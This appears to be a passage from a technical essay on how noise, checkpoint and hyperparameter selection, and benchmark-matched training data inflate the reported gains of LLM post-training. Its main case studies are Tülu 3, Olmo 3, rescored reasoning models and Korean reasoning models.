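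That is weak evidence of harm. The team reports 17 scores for this model, and about one in twenty comparisons would cross the same threshold by chance alone. The calculation also assumes that repeating the reinforcement learning run would produce the same model. In a separate comparison, Ettinger and colleagues trained the 7B DPO checkpoint for 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning and measured 50.2 on GPQA in a single evaluation, a rise of 1.6 points. Whether the stage appears to raise or lower the GPQA score therefore depends on which checkpoint represents it. The change on IFEval is much clearer, with the three-run average rising from 75.9 to 88.2.

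### Thirty questions, many samples

AIME has only 30 problems a year. Ettinger and colleagues had the model answer each problem 32 times and averaged the results to get a steadier score. This removes most of the sampling noise but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

Suppose a model has its own chance of solving each problem. Let V be the variance of that chance from one problem to the next, and let W be the average variance of a single right-or-wrong answer when the problem is fixed. With N problems and K answers to each, the score as a measure of the general skill has variance

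(V + W/K) / N

Raising K shrinks only the second term. For example, if a model solves half of all such problems 95 percent of the time and the other half 15 percent of the time, its true skill is 55 percent, V is 0.16 and W is 0.0875. On 30 problems, the standard error is 9.1 points with one answer per problem, 7.4 with 32 answers and 7.3 with infinitely many. Repeating the 32-answer evaluation on the same 30 problems would change the score by only about one point, which could easily make the score seem precise.

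The choice of problems affects the measured effect of a training stage less than it affects a single score, because problems that are easy or hard both before and after the stage cancel in the subtraction. But training rarely helps equally on every problem. A stage might raise the chance of success from 20 to 70 percent on six of the 30 problems and change nothing on the rest. The measured effect would be 10 points, with a standard error of about 3.7 points from the choice of problems, and collecting more answers to the same problems would not reduce that error.

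Olmo 3's scores suggest this kind of variation. From DPO to the final model, the 7B Think model lost 3.0 points on AIME 2024 and gained 1.9 on AIME 2025. With three runs of 32 answers per problem, sampling noise adds a standard error of at most 0.9 points to each of the four scores, so it is unlikely to explain the 4.9-point gap between the two changes. The training after DPO probably helped with some kinds of problem and hurt with others, and the two exams contained different mixtures of them. Averaged over the 60 problems from both years, the model lost about half a point.

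### Choosing learning rates

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. Unlike the seed, it can improve a model, so the gain from picking the best learning rate is partly real and partly luck.

At 8B, Lambert and colleagues tried eleven combinations of preference-tuning algorithm and settings on an early SFT checkpoint that averaged 55.7. The results ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, and only two of the eleven improved on the checkpoint. One set of DPO settings scored 53.4 after three passes through the data and 57.3 after one. The search almost certainly found a better recipe, because these gaps are much larger than the seed noise measured at 8B. Preference tuning gained 1.6 points with the best settings but lost 1.7 on average across all eleven combinations. The gain from a tuned recipe therefore shows what preference tuning can achieve after a search, and another team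 that uses the same algorithm with untuned settings may see a loss.

The evidence at 70B is thinner. The team compared learning rates for DPO on two preference mixtures, again starting from an older SFT checkpoint.

| Learning rate | Earlier mixture | Final mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.74 | 71.14 |
| 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.17 | 74.35 |

The higher learning rate did better on the earlier mixture but worse on the final one. Two other rates on the earlier mixture scored about 71.1. The team used 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ for its final models. If DPO runs at 70B vary as much as the SFT runs did, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The 1.6-point gap on the earlier mixture would then be unremarkable, and the 3.2-point gap on the final mixture would be suggestive at best. DPO runs may well vary less, since they are shorter and use smaller learning rates, but one run per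 setting isn't enough to tell.

The team did not always choose the highest-scoring option. In a comparison of chat templates, the fixed text that separates a user's message from the model's reply, they chose a template that averaged 52.8 over one that averaged 53.0 because it caused fewer complications in later stages. Given the seed noise at 8B, this choice probably sacrificed very little performance.

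Ettinger and colleagues describe a similar process for Olmo 3 Think. They tried four learning rates for SFT, used their evaluation suite to identify the best candidates, and judged each candidate's behaviour with a set of informal questions. They then merged two checkpoints trained with different learning rates to make the final SFT checkpoint. For DPO they varied the learning rate and the amount of data, and the same suite and informal questions guided their choice. The informal questions make selection depend slightly less on benchmark scores, but the team also reports the effects of each training stage using the same benchmark scores it used to pick candidates.

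### Choosing checkpoints during reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning run produces many candidate models, because the model changes throughout and developers can stop at any point. The Tülu 3 team scored their models every 100 training steps at 8B and every 40 at 70B, and at every size they kept a checkpoint from before the end of the run. At 8B they also tried several values of β, which sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and two DPO models as starting points.

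The team chose the final 8B checkpoint based on MATH and IFEval, so the RLVR gains of 1.7 points on MATH and 1.3 on IFEval are the most exposed to selection bias. The 3.3-point gain on GSM8K is probably less inflated because the team didn't use that benchmark directly in its choice, although the model had trained on GSM8K problems. Other 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K and 84.8 on IFEval but did worse elsewhere. If the team had chosen a checkpoint for either score alone, it could have reported an RLVR gain over the released DPO checkpoint of 5.1 points on GSM8K or 3.7 on IFEval.

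The planned 70B run was 400,000 answers at 640 per step, or about 625 steps, so scoring every 40 steps would give about 15 checkpoints. RLVR added 0.7 points on MATH at this size. If 15 independent scores had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the best would typically beat their average by about that much through luck alone. Neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all their training, so the effective number of candidates is below 15. Even so, a gain of 0.7 points is too small to credit to RLVR without repeating the run.

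Large runs can leave less room for selection because they are expensive. At 405B the team did little tuning and trained for only 75 RLVR steps, and the MATH score had already risen by more than five points after 25 steps. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues couldn't afford to compare all the reinforcement learning datasets in full runs, so they trained on one dataset at a time from an intermediate SFT checkpoint and watched the evaluation scores over the first 500 to 1,000 steps. They released the 32B Think model after 750 steps, later continued the same run to 2,300 steps, and stopped because they ran out of compute. An endpoint set by the compute budget is less likely to coincide with a lucky score than one that developers pick from a graph of scores.

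The Olmo 3 team also repeated its 7B reinforcement learning run on faster infrastructure and reports similar performance. A full repeat is the right way to check whether a result depends on luck in training, but few projects can afford one. This repeat suggests that the large gains in instruction following were not luck, but "similar" is too vague to confirm or rule out an effect of one or two points.

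### Rescoring reasoning models

In early 2025 many groups published small models trained with reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems, often with the AIME 2024 score as the headline result. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, rescored these models under the same conditions.

Hochlehnert and colleagues first measured how much scores vary when the model stays the same. They ran nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with 20 sampling seeds each on two math contests, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC 2023 (40 problems), and on a 500-problem subset of MATH. AIME scores varied by up to 15 points between seeds. They describe the standard deviations as 5 to 15 points, but 15 is more plausible as a full range. Independent sampling on 30 problems can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points, and the largest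 in their own AIME 2024 results is 8.9. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on benchmarks this small.

Evaluation settings also affected scores. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computing clusters moved AIME 2024 scores by up to 8 points, even when averaged over several seeds. A team that compares a new checkpoint under favourable settings with an old one under the settings its developers published can therefore measure a large gain from a training stage that had no effect.

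Hochlehnert and colleagues then evaluated the published models on six mathematics benchmarks, with ten runs each for the AIME and AMC contests and three for the others. One set of models, Open-RS, started from a 1.5B model that DeepSeek had finetuned on the output of its R1 reasoning model. The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement over the starting model. Models from some other projects did improve on AIME 2024, and the researchers compared those gains with gains on the newer AIME 2025.

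| Model after reinforcement learning | Starting model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | R1-Distill 1.5B | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| II-Thought | R1-Distill 1.5B | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill 1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill 1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret the smaller gains on AIME 2025 as overfitting. The evidence is strongest for LIMR, where the two gains differ by 10.9 points, nearly five times the standard error from sampling. For FastCuRL they differ by 2.9 points, about one standard error, so its gain may have transferred fully. DeepScaleR's gain transferred almost completely.

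Even LIMR's result has other possible explanations. Its starting model solved only 8.7 percent of AIME 2025, compared with 20.7 percent of AIME 2024, so the newer exam may have contained few additional problems that a modestly better model could solve. Both exams are also very small. The researchers compared finished models, so they couldn't tell whether the developers had picked a checkpoint for its AIME 2024 score, trained on data that suited that exam, or done neither.

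Hochlehnert and colleagues found that supervised finetuning on worked reasoning generally produced more consistent gains than reinforcement learning, but did not guarantee them. OpenThinker2, a finetuned 7B model, beat its predecessor OpenThinker by 22.5 points on AIME 2024 and 15.0 on AIME 2025, but scored 6.7 points lower on the MATH subset and 8.7 lower on OlympiadBench. The researchers attribute this to overfitting in the choice of training data, and note that the developers' announcement did not include the benchmarks where scores fell.

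The rescoring also involved some selection, because the researchers tuned temperature and similar settings for each model and compared the models' best scores. This is fairer than comparing a tuned model with an untuned one, but it raises every score a little, and the noisiest scores most.

### Averaging scores and merging weights

One way to avoid picking a lucky checkpoint is to average the benchmark scores of the last several checkpoints in a run instead of using only the final score. Heineman and colleagues tested this on base models. Across the last 30 checkpoints of one 1B run, the highest and lowest accuracies on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, differed by 1.7 points.

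Averaging scores across checkpoints made small models slightly more useful for predicting which of two pretraining datasets would be better for a 1B model. Predictions from 60-million-parameter models, based on average performance over 30 tasks, were correct 68.9 percent of the time with final-checkpoint scores and 71.3 percent with averaged scores. On individual benchmarks, accuracy mostly changed by less than one percentage point, and it fell slightly on a few. Averaging during training also helped predict which of two unfinished models would end up ahead, which can help a team stop weak runs early.

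A team can also use a single run to tell roughly which benchmarks are noisy across seeds, by measuring how much scores vary between the last checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues trained ten 1B models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between the last checkpoints of a run also varied more between runs, with R² values of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. This may work less well in post-training. In Tülu 3's SFT and DPO stages, the learning rate falls steadily, so the last few checkpoints may be almost identical even when another seed would produce a quite different model.

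Merging averages the weights of several models into one, often called a model soup. At 70B, Lambert and colleagues merged the SFT runs that had scored 70.0 and 72.6, and the result scored 72.5, well above the midpoint of 71.3. At 8B, merging runs that had scored 59.9 and 60.1 produced a model that scored 60.2. The merged models were about as good as the best single runs, so the team kept the single runs for simplicity.

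Merging could make a recipe's result depend less on one seed, and the 70B case is encouraging because the weak run hurt the merged model so little. But these were the best merges the team found, so their scores also reflect selection. Testing whether merging reduces seed noise would require making several merges from separate groups of runs and comparing how much their scores vary. Developers can also vary which checkpoints they merge and with what weights, which gives them more candidates to compare on the development suite. To ablate a merged recipe fairly, the team would have to merge the ablated runs too.

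## Tülu 3's comparison of development and unseen benchmarks

Measuring how much of a model's gain is specific to one benchmark requires testing it on a held-out benchmark for the same skill, not retraining it. Lambert and colleagues published such a test of Tülu 3 at 8B and 70B in November 2024. They scored the checkpoint from each stage, and several ablated SFT models, on both the development and unseen suites.

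### How the team built the unseen suite

In the talk *Open General-purpose Language Model Adaptation*, Dasigi (2025), a researcher on the project, explains that the team ran the unseen evaluations only at the end of development. The unseen questions did affect the training data in one way, because the team dropped datasets that overlapped with them.

An evaluation also needs a prompt, sometimes with worked examples, and a rule for extracting the answer from the model's output. For the development suite, the team adapted formats from earlier work and adjusted them as problems came up. It designed the unseen formats separately, aiming to resemble ordinary use. The unseen prompts explain the task, ask for brief reasoning and specify how to write the final answer, without a series of worked examples presented as earlier turns of a conversation. The extraction rules allow small departures from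 the requested form.

The team tried these formats on older models and found that scores on DeepMind Mathematics depended heavily on the format. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 21.2 with a prompt adapted from base-model evaluation and 54.7 with the new prompt. With the same change, Llama 3.1 8B finetuned on the older Tülu 2 data fell from 21.7 to 13.6. The team also refined the prompt and the rules for extracting answers by studying these models' outputs, so it could not account for output patterns that only Tülu 3 would have.

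Using different formats for the development and unseen suites makes the test stricter. If both suites had used the same prompts, a model that had merely learned to handle those prompts would have gained on both. But different formats also make a small gain on the unseen suite harder to interpret, because the skill may not have improved, or the model may have written good answers in a form that the scoring rule missed.

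### Stage effects on both suites

For the stage comparison, Lambert and colleagues report one development and one unseen benchmark per skill. Each cell in the table gives two changes calculated from their scores, first for the development benchmark and then for the unseen one. IFEval-OOD is the team's variant of IFEval with different constraints.

| Benchmark pair | 8B, DPO | 8B, RLVR | 8B, both stages | 70B, DPO | 70B, RLVR | 70B, both stages |
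|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU / GPQA | +2.8 / −0.7 | −0.5 / +4.5 | +2.3 / +3.8 | +4.4 / +4.7 | −0.2 / 0.0 | +4.2 / +4.7 |
| BigBenchHard / AGIEval | −2.1 / +5.6 | +0.2 / −2.5 | −1.9 / +3.1 | −0.9 / +1.8 | +0.2 / 0.0 | −0.7 / +1.8 |
| MATH / DeepMind Mathematics | +10.5 / +0.7 | +1.7 / +2.4 | +12.2 / +3.1 | +8.6 / −0.3 | +0.7 / +0.4 | +9.3 / +0.1 |
| HumanEval / BigCodeBench | −2.3 / −2.0 | 0.0 / −2.1 | −2.3 / −4.1 | −0.5 / +10.8 | 0.0 / −1.4 | −0.5 / +9.4 |
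| IFEval / IFEval-OOD | +8.3 / +6.3 | +1.3 / +0.4 | +9.6 / +6.7 | +0.5 / −0.4 | +0.6 / +1.4 | +1.1 / +1.0 |
| Average of the five | +3.4 / +2.0 | +0.5 / +0.5 | +3.9 / +2.5 | +2.4 / +3.4 | +0.2 / 0.0 | +2.6 / +3.4 |

Lambert and colleagues conclude that the pipeline generalizes well because the final models have the best average on both suites. At 70B, the DPO checkpoint ties with the final model on the unseen average. The averages support their conclusion, since the unseen average rose about two thirds as much as the development average at 8B and rose more than it at 70B.

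The 70B result depends heavily on coding. The team used a subset of BigCodeBench with only 148 problems, and a model passes a problem if any of ten attempts works. The 70B model went from passing 18 problems to passing 32, and those 14 extra problems account for 1.9 points of the 3.4-point rise in the unseen average. Without the pair of coding benchmarks, the averages rise by 3.5 points on development and 1.9 on unseen at 70B, and by 5.6 and 4.2 at 8B. Dropping a benchmark after seeing its score is also a form of selection, so these figures are no more trustworthy than the originals, but they do show that whether the 70B recipe looks better or worse on unseen tests depends on a handful of programming problems.

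The 8B model went from 17 problems to 11 on the same benchmark, losing some at each stage. The paper says the later stages still improve reasoning and coding performance on the harder unseen tests, which is true of reasoning at both sizes and coding at 70B, but not of coding at 8B. However, a drop of six problems is weak evidence of real harm. It equals 4.1 points, and the standard error of the difference would be about 3.4 points if the two scores were independent. The 70B model's rise of 9.4 points is a little over twice its standard error.

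The 70B development average also depends on which of the paper's two sets of BigBenchHard scores is used. In the scores behind this table, BigBenchHard falls by 0.7 points from SFT to the final model, but elsewhere in the paper Lambert and colleagues report scores for the same checkpoints that rise by 2.4 points. With those scores, the development average would rise by 3.3 points, almost exactly as much as the unseen average.

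### Transfer ratios

A transfer ratio (here, the unseen gain over the development gain) is easy to read when the development gain is large and almost useless when that gain is small. If both gains have a standard error of e, and the errors are independent, then a ratio R based on a development gain of D has a standard error of roughly

(e / D) · √(1 + R²)

The margins below assume that e is 1.5 points. That value is only illustrative, and for GPQA and BigCodeBench it is probably too low.

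| Skill | Ratio at 8B | Ratio at 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.25 ± 0.13 | 0.01 ± 0.16 |
| Instruction following | 0.70 ± 0.19 | 0.9 ± 1.8 |
| Knowledge | 1.7 ± 1.3 | 1.1 ± 0.5 |
| Reasoning | none, development score fell | none, development score fell |
| Coding | none, development score fell | none, development score fell |

Three of the six ratios are reasonably precise: those for mathematics at both sizes and for instruction following at 8B. Most of the instruction-following gain at 8B carried over to the unseen benchmarks, but little or none of the mathematics gain did at either size. The knowledge ratios are consistent with full transfer, but also with much less.

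The ratio isn't useful where the development score fell. Coding at 8B would have a ratio of 1.8 because both scores dropped, and coding at 70B would have a ratio of about −19.

Differences in scoring can also change a ratio. The knowledge ratio at 8B starts from an MMLU score of 65.9 for the SFT checkpoint, but Lambert and colleagues report 62.1 for the same checkpoint in their data ablations. Starting from 62.1 would change the ratio from 1.7 to 0.6, even though the model and its unseen score are the same, so the two sets of MMLU scores can't be combined.

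### Whether RLVR gains carried over

Dasigi concludes more specifically from the same scores that RLVR generalizes to unseen mathematics and instruction following. This would be reassuring, because the RLVR stage used problems from MATH's training split and constraints from IFEval's list. Choosing the 8B checkpoint by its MATH and IFEval scores could also inflate the gains on those development benchmarks, but not the gains on unseen ones.

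All four relevant scores on unseen benchmarks rose. DeepMind Mathematics rose by 2.4 points at 8B and 0.4 at 70B, and IFEval-OOD rose by 0.4 and 1.4. These gains total 4.6 points, compared with 4.3 on the matching development benchmarks, so there is no sign that the gains shrank on unseen benchmarks.

But each of these changes is small compared with others in the same stage. RLVR at 8B raised GPQA by 4.5 points, lowered AGIEval by 2.5 and lowered BigCodeBench by 2.1, although its training data included no science questions or code. The GPQA gain accounts for the model's entire knowledge gain on the unseen suite. Some of this may be real, since a model that reasons more carefully about arithmetic might, for example, do better on physics questions. But Ai2's repeat scoring for Olmo 3 gave GPQA a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and changes of that size can easily arise by chance. Dasigi's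 conclusion fits the evidence, but one run at each size isn't enough to establish it.

### Data choices that carried over

Lambert and colleagues also scored their ablated 8B SFT models on the unseen suite. Each cell below gives the change on the development benchmark after removing the data, followed by the change on the unseen benchmark. WildChat is a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.

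| Data removed | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.1 / +0.7 | +1.0 / −2.1 | −8.0 / −9.0 | −0.2 / −2.7 | −2.2 / +0.7 | −1.9 / −2.5 |
| WildChat | −1.1 / −0.4 | −2.3 / −3.1 | +0.3 / −1.1 | −0.9 / −4.1 | −2.7 / +3.2 | −1.3 / −1.1 |
| Safety | −0.1 / 0.0 | +0.4 / −0.6 | +1.1 / +0.3 | −1.7 / −0.7 | −1.8 / 0.0 | −0.4 / −0.2 |

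The mathematics data is the clearest success. Removing it lowered scores by 8.0 points on MATH and 9.0 on the unseen DeepMind Mathematics, so its benefit carried over in full. The data may also have helped on AGIEval, which fell by 2.1 points while the other reasoning benchmark, BigBenchHard, rose by 1.0. Two of the eight AGIEval exams that the team used are mathematics tests. If the whole fall came from those two, each would have dropped by about 8 points, close to the losses on the two mathematics benchmarks.

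Ablations usually favor the full recipe, and these unseen scores avoid part of that bias. The full mixture still had the highest average on the unseen suite, where luck on the development suite gives it no advantage. It may still benefit from better tuning in general, because nobody adjusted the ablated mixtures to make up for the missing data.

The alignment tax was close to zero on the benchmarks that the team had used to tune the mixture, and the safety row shows a similar result on the unseen benchmarks. Without the safety data, the DeepMind Mathematics score rose by 0.3 points, two benchmark scores did not change, and the average fell slightly. Single training runs can't rule out a tax of about a point, but it now looks unlikely that the choice of benchmarks hid a large one for these five skills.

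Lambert and colleagues say that their data choices generalized to the unseen benchmarks on average but overfitted to the development benchmarks in instruction following, and to some extent in knowledge and reasoning. The evidence for instruction following is fairly strong. Removing WildChat lowered IFEval by 2.7 points and raised IFEval-OOD by 3.2, and removing the synthetic data for particular skills lowered IFEval by 19 points but did not lower IFEval-OOD. The evidence for knowledge and reasoning is weak, because the best ablated model beat the full mixture by only 0.7 points on both GPQA and AGIEval, which is about three answers on a test of 400 questions.

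### Why DPO raised MATH and not DeepMind Mathematics

From SFT to the final model, MATH scores rose more than DeepMind Mathematics scores, by 9.1 points at 8B and 9.2 at 70B. Nearly all of this difference arose during DPO, which changed MATH scores by 10.5 points at 8B and 8.6 at 70B, and DeepMind Mathematics scores by 0.7 and −0.3.

Picking a lucky run probably doesn't explain a gap this large. The average scores of the fourteen preference mixtures spanned 1.7 points. Even if MATH scores varied several times as much, the best of fourteen would be unlikely to gain nine points by luck, and this would have had to happen at both model sizes.

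The two mathematics benchmarks also measure related skills, since the mathematics data in the SFT stage raised both scores by similar amounts. A difference in difficulty does little to explain their different gains after SFT, because both benchmarks left plenty of room for improvement. The 8B SFT checkpoint scored 31.5 on MATH and 32.3 on DeepMind Mathematics, and the 70B checkpoint scored 53.7 and 49.7. Difficulty is a more serious concern for instruction following, where the 8B model started at 72.8 on IFEval and 17.6 on IFEval-OOD. One way to allow for different starting points is to compare changes in the logarithm of the odds (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones). This changes the transfer ratio from 0.70 to 0.73 for instruction following at 8B and from 0.25 to 0.26 for mathematics, so the conclusions stay the same.

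Lambert and colleagues found the same split when they varied the amount of preference data. Training on larger sets with more distinct prompts had raised their development scores, and the final mixtures have more than 270,000 examples for the 8B model and 330,000 for the 70B model. The average score on the unseen suite also improved with more data, so the decision to scale up generally held for unseen benchmarks. However, the trends on MATH and DeepMind Mathematics differed, and the team concluded that its development process had somewhat overfitted to MATH.

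Lambert and colleagues suggest that formatting is the cause. The expected answers in MATH are often in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, while those in DeepMind Mathematics are in plain text, such as "x**2" for a square. They noticed that their models tended to use LaTeX on both, even though the DeepMind prompt describes the plain format and gives examples of it. They say this often interfered with the models' reasoning and also caused the rules for extracting answers to fail.

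If the scoring rule rejected correct answers because of their notation, DPO may have improved mathematics by much more than the unseen score shows, and the ratio of 0.25 is too low. If using the notation made the models reason worse, they did get worse at problems in plain text, and the ratio is a fair measure of what a user would experience. Lambert and colleagues call formatting their main hypothesis but do not report how many answers were marked wrong because of each effect. Rescoring the existing outputs with a rule that accepts LaTeX would separate the two effects without any training.

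The SFT mathematics data raised scores on both benchmarks, so any LaTeX habit it taught did not stop the model from improving on DeepMind Mathematics. If the formatting explanation is right, the habit must have grown stronger or done more damage during DPO. That is plausible, since preference tuning changes style a great deal, but the paper does not report how often the models used LaTeX at each stage.

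Comparison with other models suggests that the effect is large. These three all start from the same Llama 3.1 70B base model.

| Model | MATH | DeepMind Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B | 63.0 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 56.4 | 62.4 |
| Hermes 3 70B | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Tülu 3 leads Hermes 3 by 21 points on MATH and is level with it on DeepMind Mathematics. Lambert and colleagues point out that outsiders do not know whether Meta or Nous Research, which made Hermes 3, used the unseen benchmarks themselves, so the comparison may favour the other two models. Even so, the three models rank in a different order on each mathematics benchmark.

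### Skills the comparison left out

The stage comparison uses five of the seven unseen benchmarks and leaves out some of the largest development gains. The largest of these was on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's. The 8B model's score rose from 12.4 after SFT to 34.5 in the final model. The unseen benchmark closest to AlpacaEval 2 is HREF, the team's own test of eleven kinds of everyday task, but Lambert and colleagues report HREF scores only for finished models.

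Part of Tülu 3's gain on AlpacaEval 2 may be specific to that benchmark. Tülu 3 8B beat Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 10.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 but trailed it by 5.8 on HREF. At 70B, it was 16.4 points ahead on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.3 behind on HREF. The two tests also have different biases. HREF uses one Llama model as its main judge and another as the opponent, which may help Llama Instruct. GPT-4o rated the preference data used to train Tülu 3, which may help it on AlpacaEval 2, where the opponent is GPT-4 Turbo. HREF scores for the SFT and DPO checkpoints would show how much of the gain carried over, because the same judge would score both.

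Tülu 3 has no unseen benchmark for safety, the area where the later training stages lowered scores most consistently. From SFT to the final model, the average over six safety tests fell by 7.6 points at 8B. At 70B it fell from 94.4 after SFT to 89.0 after DPO and 88.3 after RLVR. More than half of the 8B drop came from Do-Anything-Now, a set of 300 jailbreak prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The 8B model handled 88.3 percent of them correctly after SFT and 62.0 percent at the end. Its score rose from 90.4 to 93.3 on XSTest, which also checks that a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous.

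The development scores show that safety got worse, but not how much it declined in general. The SFT data included examples from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, and two of the six safety tests come from the same projects. The SFT checkpoint may therefore have scored higher on these tests than it would on unfamiliar ones. On a new safety benchmark, the drop could be smaller because the starting score would be lower, or larger because the effects of the safety training might be even more fragile there. Dasigi lists "Generalization in safety is low" among the project's lessons, without giving a figure. A held-out benchmark would have been especially useful for safety.

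### Held-in and held-out gains in Korean models

Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) make a similar comparison across more models in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*. They finetuned nine models of 4 to 35 billion parameters to reason about Korean questions, using Yi-Sang-HQ, a training set of 260,000 examples with reasoning written by another model, Qwen3-32B. To choose the data, they ran over a hundred ablations and monitored them on a development suite of "held-in" benchmarks. They scored the held-out benchmarks once, after finishing all ablations and training.

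The held-in scores shaped the recipe. Exam questions raised scores on KMMLU-Redux, a broad Korean knowledge test, more than any other type of data did, and the team included them in the final set. Adding more everyday or medical questions either lowered the held-in scores or didn't raise them, so the team left both types out.

Across all nine models, finetuning raised scores by an average of 21.6 points on held-in benchmarks and 16.2 on held-out ones, a transfer ratio of 0.75. The averages for each benchmark, calculated from the scores Son and colleagues report, are as follows.

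| Skill | Held-in gains | Held-out gains |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | KMMLU-Redux +24.1 | KMMLU-Hard +22.0, KMMLU-Pro +10.1 |
| Mathematics | MATH in Korean +24.6, AIME 2024 in Korean +24.5 | KSM +31.1 |
| Korean language and culture | HAE-RAE Bench +13.2 | CLIcK +10.2, KoBALT +7.7 |

Much of the overall gap between held-in and held-out gains comes from the mix of skills. Mathematics improved the most, and it makes up two of the four held-in benchmarks but only one of the five held-out ones. Giving each skill equal weight reduces the gap from 5.4 points to 1.9, with gains of 20.6 held-in and 18.7 held-out. In mathematics, the held-out gain was larger than the held-in gain, perhaps because the models started much lower on KSM, a set of Korean competition problems, than on MATH.

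These ratios look better than Tülu 3's partly because the Korean test is easier to pass. All the benchmarks require the final answer in the same boxed format, and an answer without the box counts as wrong, so a model that learns to use the box gains on both suites. This probably explains some of the largest improvements. Before finetuning, Qwen 2.5 14B scored 24.4 on KMMLU-Redux, while the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B scored 52.6. Learning one format would not help as evenly on Tülu 3's unseen suite, which has its own prompts and answer formats.

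KMMLU-Hard and KMMLU-Redux are both drawn from an older benchmark, KMMLU, so they may share questions. KMMLU-Pro is more independent because it uses professional licensing exams. The gain there was 10.1 points, 42 percent of the gain on KMMLU-Redux. As in Tülu 3, the gain shrank most on the held-out test least like the development test.

Some losses also appeared on both held-in and held-out benchmarks. The 35B model fell by 5.1 points on HAE-RAE Bench and 5.7 on CLIcK, which both test knowledge of Korean language and culture. These drops conflict with the paper's statement that only two scores declined, both by less than two points. In this case, the held-in result alone would have shown the team the loss.

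Son and colleagues acknowledge that repeated use of the held-in benchmarks could cause overfitting and that gains were larger on them than on the held-out benchmarks. They defend the practice as a necessary compromise because building a dataset requires some measure of progress, and they want to keep separate held-out benchmarks for the final evaluation. They add that models gain less when they start from a higher score, and that the held-out benchmarks are harder.

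If lower starting scores leave more room for improvement, the nine models should have gained more on the held-out suite, where they averaged 29 before finetuning, than on the held-in benchmarks, where they averaged 41. Greater difficulty could still explain a smaller gain, but the paper does not include a comparison that would test this, such as scores for some of the rejected data mixtures on the held-out suite. If those mixtures showed the same gap between the suites as the chosen one, difficulty would be the likely cause. A wider gap for the chosen mixture would suggest that selection contributed.

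## Training data written to match a benchmark

A developer who knows what a benchmark tests can write thousands of new training exercises of the same kind. None of them is copied from the test, so a search for overlapping text finds nothing, but they still train the model on the skills the benchmark scores. The best-documented case is IFEval, which tests whether a model follows constraints that a program can check.

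### Writing data for 25 constraint types

*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) describes IFEval as having 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint. One type limits the number of sentences in the response. Others require a particular keyword, a list or JSON output.

Lambert and colleagues built training data for Tülu 3 from the same 25 types. They wrote one or two example instructions by hand for each type, 33 in all. They then gave GPT-4o one example at a time, together with a persona (a short description of an imaginary person, such as a machine-learning researcher), and asked for a new instruction to match. They used a second request to get the answer. They drew on about 250,000 personas to keep the instructions varied, and produced 29,980 instructions with answers for the SFT stage.

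Later stages also used IFEval's list of constraint types. For preference tuning, the team added constraints of these types to 65,530 ordinary prompts. In the RLVR stage, a program rewarded the model for obeying the same types of constraint on 14,973 prompts.

IFEval-OOD, the team's unseen counterpart to IFEval, has 52 constraints from outside the list. One requires an emoji at the end of every sentence, and another requires successive words to start with successive letters of the alphabet. Most of its prompts combine a real user's request with one of these constraints, and people checked that the two fit together. Apart from their constraints, IFEval and IFEval-OOD are very similar.

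### Removing the persona data

One of Tülu 3's ablations removed all the persona data from the SFT mixture, which meant dropping five datasets with about 285,000 of the 939,344 examples. Only a tenth of the removed examples concerned instruction following, and the rest were mathematics and Python problems.

| Benchmark | Full mixture | Without persona data |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 72.8 | 53.6 |
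| IFEval-OOD | 17.6 | 18.0 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 76.8 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 84.5 |

The instruction-following examples almost certainly caused most of the 19-point drop on IFEval, because removing all the mathematics data in a separate ablation lowered IFEval by only 2.2 points. The same examples did nothing measurable for IFEval-OOD. (Lambert and colleagues write that the persona data improved every skill it targeted, but GSM8K rose slightly without it.)

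The model had not trained on IFEval's prompts, so it had learned to obey these types of constraint in new requests. It had not improved on other types.

The ablation makes it very unlikely that the improvement on IFEval transferred fully to IFEval-OOD, but it could have missed a gain of a few points. The persona data multiplied the odds of success on IFEval by 2.3. The same change in odds on IFEval-OOD would have raised the score from 18 to about 34, but the score stayed at 18. This calculation assumes that all the constraints respond equally to training, which is unlikely if some are beyond any 8B model. The test may also be so hard that an 8B model, which fails four prompts in five, needs a large gain in skill before its score moves. Noise could also hide a small gain, because the difference between two scores near 18 has a standard error of about three points if the test has about 300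 prompts.

### The same gap in other developers' models

Lambert and colleagues report IFEval and IFEval-OOD scores for five finished models: two sizes of Tülu 3, two of Llama 3.1 Instruct, and Hermes 3 70B. All five scored between 51 and 58 points lower on IFEval-OOD. They conclude that models generally overfit to IFEval, and suggest that those with high IFEval scores have probably specialised in its constraints.

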